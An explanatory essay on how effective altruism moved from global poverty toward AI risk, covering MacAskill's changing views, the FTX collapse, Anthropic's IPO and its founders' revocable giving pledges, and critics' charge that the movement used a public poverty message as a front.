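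Davis argues that AI safety fails Coefficient Giving's own tests. He doesn't think it is tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe, or neglected, because investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic's value reflects the profits that investors expect from AI, and most of the money that AI companies raise pays for building AI rather than making it safe. More research could also achieve something without a complete plan.

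His stronger argument is that safety research often makes models more capable, and he gives interpretability and training models on human feedback as examples. A grant for such work may speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. 80,000 Hours' scoring method has no separate entry for this kind of harm, so a problem can rank first even if some grants for it do damage.

### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

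MacAskill personally helped recruit Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who cared about animal welfare. Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill told him about earning to give, according to Torres (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account by a former sympathiser. Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street, the trading firm that Wage had chosen, and later made a fortune in cryptocurrency.

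In February 2022 FTX's foundation opened the Future Fund, which was to spend at least $100 million that year on improving humanity's long-run prospects. AI was one of its main funding areas, and MacAskill was an adviser. On 10 November, as FTX was failing, he resigned with the fund's staff, who warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

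After FTX collapsed, the legal body that MacAskill's organisations shared, by then renamed Effective Ventures, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate nearly $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The organisations it housed then began to become independent.

The effect on ordinary giving is harder to separate from other causes. Giving What We Can gained new pledges about 40 per cent more slowly in 2023 and 2024 than in the previous three years, while its yearly costs were about two and a half times as high. Whitfield attributes the slowdown partly to slower growth in the wider movement and partly to the organisation not focusing on new pledges until 2024. Separating from its parent organisation added one-off costs. Giving What We Can had estimated that it caused $30 of donations to highly effective charities for every dollar it spent. Its estimate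 fell to $6 for 2023 and 2024, partly because it changed its method, and was $7 for 2025.

MacAskill's early defence of earning to give did not allow for a movement coming to rely on a single donor, and therefore on how that donor made the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity connected with the movement, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

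### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven founders have promised 80 per cent of their stakes to philanthropy. They held about 1.69 billion shares, so the promised portion was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

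There are three other sources of money. The values below for employees and the company match are scaled down from *TechCrunch*'s estimates, which assumed a price of about $95 a share.

| | Value at $83 a share | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | Revocable; the founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put the shares into a company it owns, with no timetable for grants |
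| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $46 billion | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |

Far less money has reached recipients. Anthropic has committed $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 of it has gone to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, though this is political spending, not charity. Even after employees can give, some of their money may stay for years in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

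Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' promise in a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), he argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects, and he worried about wealth so concentrated that it would "break society". The Public Benefit Fund may pay particular groups of people directly, and Singer hopes that the new donors will give to the very poor. But the sums are so large that even a small share would transform the field. If the founders kept their promise and gave 1 per cent of the pledged money to AI risk, that would be $1.1 billion at the offer price, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on all long-term risks in 2025.

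The founders' best-documented links to effective altruism are through GiveWell. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, draws on a *New York Times* investigation that traces Amodei's involvement to 2008. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Amodei considered whether to give $10,000 to a group preventing tuberculosis in adults or to one vaccinating children. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. Amodei said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Shultz finds this unconvincing. The founders' promise, like the 10% pledge, is unenforceable.

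In October 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor argued in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* that wealthy people should consider handing much of their giving over to others. They also discussed spending donations on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development.

Letting others choose the grants could make those choices more independent, since someone with no Anthropic shares has less reason to protect the company. It would not change the founders' power over the company. Under the structure that Sataua describes, they jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and each can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. If the founders followed MacAskill's advice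 but handed the giving to other effective altruists, a small group who broadly agree with one another would decide where tens of billions of dollars went.

### Whether the movement can restrain its funders

Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has already lost its independence. Williams says it has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Gebru (2022) made this charge before Anthropic's flotation, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Writing a month after FTX failed, Gebru said the movement was driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

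Money could have this effect without anyone giving an order. Suppose a charity expects large gifts of Anthropic shares and is deciding whether to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI. If the campaign succeeded, the shares would probably fall, and so would the charity's income. *TechCrunch* estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' promise, were worth $156 billion. Over the next four days, an ordinary fall in the share price reduced that total by $12 billion. A ban on training more powerful models would presumably reduce it by much more.

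David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He says groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. His complaint is some evidence against Williams, because a movement captured by the industry would be unlikely to annoy the industry's political allies so much. The evidence is weak because a company can sincerely support rules it can afford to follow and still oppose rules that would stop it growing. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is consistent with that.

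Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI, told eNCA that without its early work nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. That probably goes too far, but the movement's donors did pay for research and advocacy when few others would. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, considers it a strength that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, so no single donor can decide what its members say. However, its finances are much more centralised than its opinions.

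Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna tried to address the conflict by moving their stake into a nonprofit, so that they would not profit from it personally. But they have not named the nonprofit, and if it supports the same causes as Coefficient Giving, the budget for AI safety will still depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

Grant records could help settle the argument. Coefficient Giving lists its grants in a public database, so a researcher could count how many went to groups that want AI development halted or that criticise Anthropic by name, and compare the years before and after Moskovitz invested. Williams would have a strong case if such groups lost their funding after attacking the company while friendlier groups kept theirs, and the defenders would have one if such groups went on receiving grants. The records would not include rejected applications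 or campaigns that charities decided not to propose. They may also omit much of the employees' money, because donor-advised funds do not have to reveal which donor recommended a grant.

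## Why the founders turned to AI risk, and how openly they did so

MacAskill says that arguments and evidence slowly changed his mind about what matters most. Todd remembers existential risk as one of the reasons for starting 80,000 Hours. Some critics say the founders used the cause of poverty to draw people into a movement whose leaders cared mainly about AI. More than one of these accounts could be true, since people can believe something for years before they act on it or talk about it publicly.

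### How MacAskill's views changed

About three years after dismissing Ord's worries about existential risk as insane, MacAskill was using similar reasoning. In *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* (2012), he asked readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, to support his two organisations. One reader worried that saving lives in poor countries might do net harm because the survivors would eat factory-farmed meat. MacAskill replied that almost all the good in saving a life comes from slightly speeding up technological progress, which helps the far larger population that will exist at the end of civilisation. If the benefit to the survivor is N, he suggested, the harm to animals might be 10N and the benefit from faster progress 1,000N, for a net gain of 991N.

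The numbers were only illustrative, but on this reasoning nearly all the value of a bed net lies in the distant future. MacAskill took the idea from a paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. MacAskill added that if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk matters far more than relieving poverty.

In 2014 MacAskill co-authored a report on the subject, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists seven authors, including Ord, Bostrom and Niel Bowerman. Around that time, staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism were meeting British officials and preparing briefs on new technologies, including AI. They got those meetings because of press interest in Giving What We Can, so publicity about poverty was already helping the work on AI.

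By 2020 MacAskill was calling longtermism his biggest realisation of the past ten years. In a talk at Harvard, MacAskill (2020) argued for it from four premises. People matter equally whenever they are born. There will probably be vast numbers of people in the future, since a typical mammal species lasts a million years and ours has existed for only 200,000. Society neglects future people because they can't vote, sue or bargain. And people alive now can improve future people's lives.

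MacAskill expected only the last premise to be controversial. To defend it, he compared the movement to a swimmer who, by pushing for about a day on a liner bound from London to New York, could make it end up in Venezuela. The comparison holds only if the liner keeps to its new course and the swimmer knows which way to push. MacAskill had evidence that some changes last. Countries that farmed with ploughs, for instance, still have fewer women in paid work. But nobody who adopted the plough foresaw that, so the example does not show that people can deliberately shape the distant future.

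Longtermism leads to a focus on AI risk only if one also believes that dangerous AI may arrive fairly soon and that work done now would make it safer. MacAskill instead built the talk around climate change, the collapse of civilisation through war or pandemics, and changes in moral values, which he thought might matter most.

In 2022 he made the case for longtermism to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*. While promoting the book, he said that he had taken a long time to accept longtermism, and that the thought of helping unknown future people had at first "left me cold". He wrote in the book that he was trying to make the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. His LessWrong comments date from that time, 2012. They are consistent with this account, because he had put his remark about existential risk conditionally and was still raising money for poverty charities.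 But they show that he already knew the main argument well enough to use it in a debate.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) denies that he has left effective altruism for AI, as some people now say, and argues that he is applying the same principles to a changed world. He sees AI as a set of predictions that bear on every cause, so someone working on global development should ask how the poor can share in the gains. He says he will focus on AI for the next five years and then reassess.

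80,000 Hours describes its own history in much the same way. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* starts with the scale of global poverty in 2009 and says the ranking has "shifted dramatically" since. New evidence explains much of what happened from 2016. It explains the founders' interest in 2011 and 2012 less well, because AI could do little then and they were responding to philosophical arguments.

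### What Todd remembers

In 80,000 Hours' oral history, Todd said the organisation was started partly to have a body that could promote existential risk as a cause. Giving What We Can would stay focused on poverty and not lead with existential risk, though its members might still give to reduce it. Todd remembered that by 2012 a group including Bowerman was keen to do something about existential risk. Wiblin remembered heated arguments, with others just as excited about animals, GiveWell's charities or growing the movement.

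Todd was speaking in June 2022, when longtermism was at its most fashionable in the movement, and he may have given existential risk more weight than it had at the founding. He had told the founding story earlier in the same conversation, and there he talked about his own career choice and earning to give.

Documents from the time support part of what he said. In the 2012 post, MacAskill described the same division of labour, with Giving What We Can dealing with poverty and 80,000 Hours open to any cause that might do a great deal of good. He named existential risk as one such cause. He also reported that, of 26 members of 80,000 Hours surveyed that May, about nine planned to donate to reduce existential risk and about sixteen to reduce poverty. The sample is tiny, but existential risk was clearly not a fringe interest among the first members.

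Ord's interest went back further. He has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute by 2007, and Bostrom helped design Giving What We Can's first logo. These details come from Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), the most thorough case against the founders' account.

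None of this makes AI the hidden purpose of 80,000 Hours. The founders let members focus on existential risk and knew that some would, but they launched the organisation with the campaign about ethical banking.

Alice Crary, a philosopher and critic of the movement, has given two accounts of its early history. Crary (2023) described an enterprise that originally worked on poverty and factory farming and took up longtermism as it grew. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, objected that the usual story leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles. Yudkowsky had started two blogs in the 2000s to improve human reasoning, partly so that there would be people clever enough to create and control intelligent machines. Some of his readers wanted to use the same ideas to do good. The two accounts are compatible because Ord got his views on giving from Singer,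 while other early members came through Yudkowsky's blogs, and the groups met online before the movement had a name.

### The charge of a public front

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when the paper came out, spent four years reading the movement's forums, archived web pages and grant records. Drawing on 4,836 documents, Gleiberman concludes that effective altruism had two messages from the beginning, one about poverty for the public and new recruits, and one about AI and existential risk for committed members.

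According to Gleiberman, effective altruists used the same words in public and among committed members, but with different meanings. In public, impartiality meant that a child in a distant country matters as much as a child next door, while among committed members it meant that someone born in a million years matters as much as someone alive today. "Evidence" meant randomised trials in public, but could mean estimates based on personal judgement when the subject was AI. A recruit who had accepted the public meanings could come to accept the others without noticing how much they differed.

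MacAskill was quite open at Harvard about extending impartiality to future generations. He described moral concern spreading from the family to the nation, to the whole world and finally to every generation, and listeners could judge that argument for themselves. The change in what counts as evidence is harder to defend. People who joined because they trusted the trials had good reason to want to be told that work on extinction has no such trials behind it.

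Gleiberman also describes a "funnel" that the Centre for Effective Altruism set out in 2018. People start as audience members and may become followers, participants, contributors and finally core members, who usually work full time on the movement's priorities. Many organisations plan recruitment this way, and it is deceptive only if recruits don't know what the later stages involve.

The most damaging document is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. A high-school student remarked that High Impact Careers, as 80,000 Hours was then called, seemed to talk only about saving lives. Someone who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should talk publicly about saving lives, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and move resources there if an excellent opportunity came up. The writer used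 a pseudonym, and Gleiberman does not identify them. But several prominent members talked to the writer on the forum, and Gleiberman found no sign that any of them doubted the claim to be a leader.

Other people said similar things later. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it raised visibility and eventually brought people to existential risk. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI charities like himself agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Neither ran MacAskill's organisations, so their remarks are better evidence about the wider movement than about its founders. Nick Beckstead, by contrast, helped to set up the Centre and led Giving What We Can's first American group. He spoke to the press about poverty while writing a doctorate on the far future, though he may have cared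 about both.

In a second paper, *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. Torres had been tracing the movement back to transhumanists since 2020. In the 2026 essay, Torres also accuses MacAskill of misleading people about money. MacAskill said on television that he gave away half his income, but did not mention that he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*. Torres attributes that figure to an unnamed person at one of the publicity firms.

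Gleiberman has firmer evidence that the Centre was secretive about money. In October 2022 Gleiberman asked the Centre to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The Centre asked why, then stopped replying, and Gleiberman got the deeds from the land registry. The Centre may still have been honest about its causes, but avoiding questions about the house is a reason to give it less benefit of the doubt.

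The best reply to the Trojan horse charge is that the poverty work was real. Most of the pledge money went to human wellbeing, far more than a front would have required. Members also discussed existential risk on public forums, often under their real names. Gleiberman accepts that the members are sincere and says the AI agenda was "hidden in plain sight".

Todd also replies that outsiders mistake effective altruism for whatever it currently recommends, whether malaria nets or "crazy AI stuff", when it is really a way of thinking, which is hard to explain without examples. That justifies using examples, but not taking nearly all of them from poverty once many of the people choosing them thought something else was more important.

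One problem for a movement that judges actions by their results is that it could conclude it would do more good by keeping some of its views quiet. Philosophers call a moral theory that works this way esoteric. The philosopher Jeff Sebo suspects that effective altruism is partly esoteric, but in a milder sense. Sebo (2024) argues that people do the most good by thinking indirectly, using that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. Someone can do that without misleading anybody. Leading with poverty to recruit people for AI work is different, and even judged by its results, it is justified only if the good the recruits do outweighs the harm from lost trust.

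### What newcomers were told

Early press coverage gave readers little reason to think about AI. When Giving What We Can had 233 members, Philosophy Now's *The Philosophy of Giving* presented 80,000 Hours as a service for people who wanted to pledge but feared they would never earn enough. A year after his report with Bostrom, MacAskill published his first book, *Doing Good Better* (2015), which he later described as being all about how to help the extreme poor.

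By the summer of 2015, the interest in AI was obvious at EA Global, the movement's main conference. It met at Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August, according to NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), which republished the opening of a report by the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews agreed with the movement's aims but left worried. He wrote that the movement had begun mostly with global poverty and was turning into a way to fund computer science research to guard against an AI apocalypse.

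Matthews kept hearing that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than ending poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Ball (2021) quotes this part of his report in *My expected value is bigger than yours*. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁶ would then save 10¹⁶ lives on average, more than a million times the number of people now alive. Matthews objected that one could defend almost anything with such numbers. His objection works against that argument, but not against people who think the risk from AI is several per cent and that the field can noticeably reduce it.

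Matthews also had a social explanation. In a passage quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he said the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests" of its members, many of them computer scientists. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply on the movement's forum, took his criticisms seriously but said that effective altruism had always been about challenging received wisdom. That is true of how effective altruism is defined, but Matthews was writing about where its attention and money were going.

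Matthews recalls in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* that he had known the movement since 2013, and in 2015 he still saw the emphasis on AI as a change. So even an interested journalist had not learned from the public message how much some of the founders already cared about existential risk. His article made their concern more widely known, Singer's book of the same year discussed AI in its last chapter, and 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its public ranking in 2016. After that, anyone who looked could find out what the leaders thought.

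Newcomers who didn't look could still be surprised. Gleiberman quotes Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and found that the introductory material was mostly about poverty, with AI in less prominent places. At a conference in Oxford he learned that most core members thought the far future more promising. He agreed with them, but was uneasy that the arrangement was somewhat like "a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, who organised a local community, reported in 2020 that people complained of a bait and switch. Another member, Jeremy, took several years to accept longtermism but never felt duped, because he had joined a movement that was supposed to follow the arguments wherever they led.

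We can't tell from these testimonies how common each reaction was. People who felt tricked and left are less likely to post on the forum, and those who stayed have reason to remember changing their minds freely. A 2017 survey of the movement found that new members typically joined out of concern about poverty and later took up other causes as well, as we would expect whether they were honestly persuaded or deliberately funnelled.

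By 2019, organisers of local groups were advised in writing that poverty and animals were easier subjects to start with, but that they should mention AI too, because mentioning only the first two could mislead people. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan had asked for a stricter rule, that people name the cause they thought best. Brennan complained that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's AI institute were writing introductions full of examples about poverty.

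### Where the movement should go now

MacAskill's 2025 essay responds to a new worry that AI safety has grown into a separate field and is absorbing the effective altruism movement. At universities, AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups. Some people who work on AI are content to let effective altruism fade away. Others want it to go back to global health, animal welfare and giving.

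MacAskill proposes a "third way", in which the movement would keep its existing causes but also work to make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well. That includes problems that AI safety usually leaves out, such as the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and who governs space.

| | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Introductory courses: causes beyond global health, animals, AI safety and biological risks | 30% or more |
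| Public debate online: the transition to a world with AGI | About 50% |
| People working mainly on the newer causes | 15% now, later 30% or more |
| People who might move into them within a few years | 50% or more |

He gives no calculation behind these figures. He argues that the newer causes are neglected. Fellowships train many people for AI safety, and some jobs in the field start at around $1 million a year including shares, while hardly any programmes prepare people to work on AI rights or coups. But the newer fields have few organisations, so he expects most people to talk about them for a while and work on something else. He says this reminds him of AI and biological risks around 2014. If he is right about 2014, part of the early gap between what members believed and what they recommended was innocent, because there were few places to send people.

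As he acknowledges, people who think an AI takeover is very likely will see little reason to spend time on anything else. People who want to return to the first causes have a different complaint, since those causes would have to share the rest of the debate with AI safety and biological risks. As for letting the movement fade, it appears to be growing. According to the summary of an interview by Wiblin (2026), recorded in February, donations grew by 40 to 50 per cent in a year, to about $1.8 billion, and the community grew by about 20 per cent, although these figures don't show which causes people joined for.

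MacAskill also thinks the movement's leaders have worried too much about its image since FTX collapsed, and that they should argue for whatever they believe is true and important. Brennan had asked for something similar eight years earlier.

Effective altruism has since become an issue in US national politics. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the ideology dangerous. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains the attacks as an attempt to discredit fears about AI before they lead to regulation. The officials treat effective altruism as a campaign about AI, which is a fair description of 80,000 Hours' current work but doesn't fit most people who took the 10% pledge.
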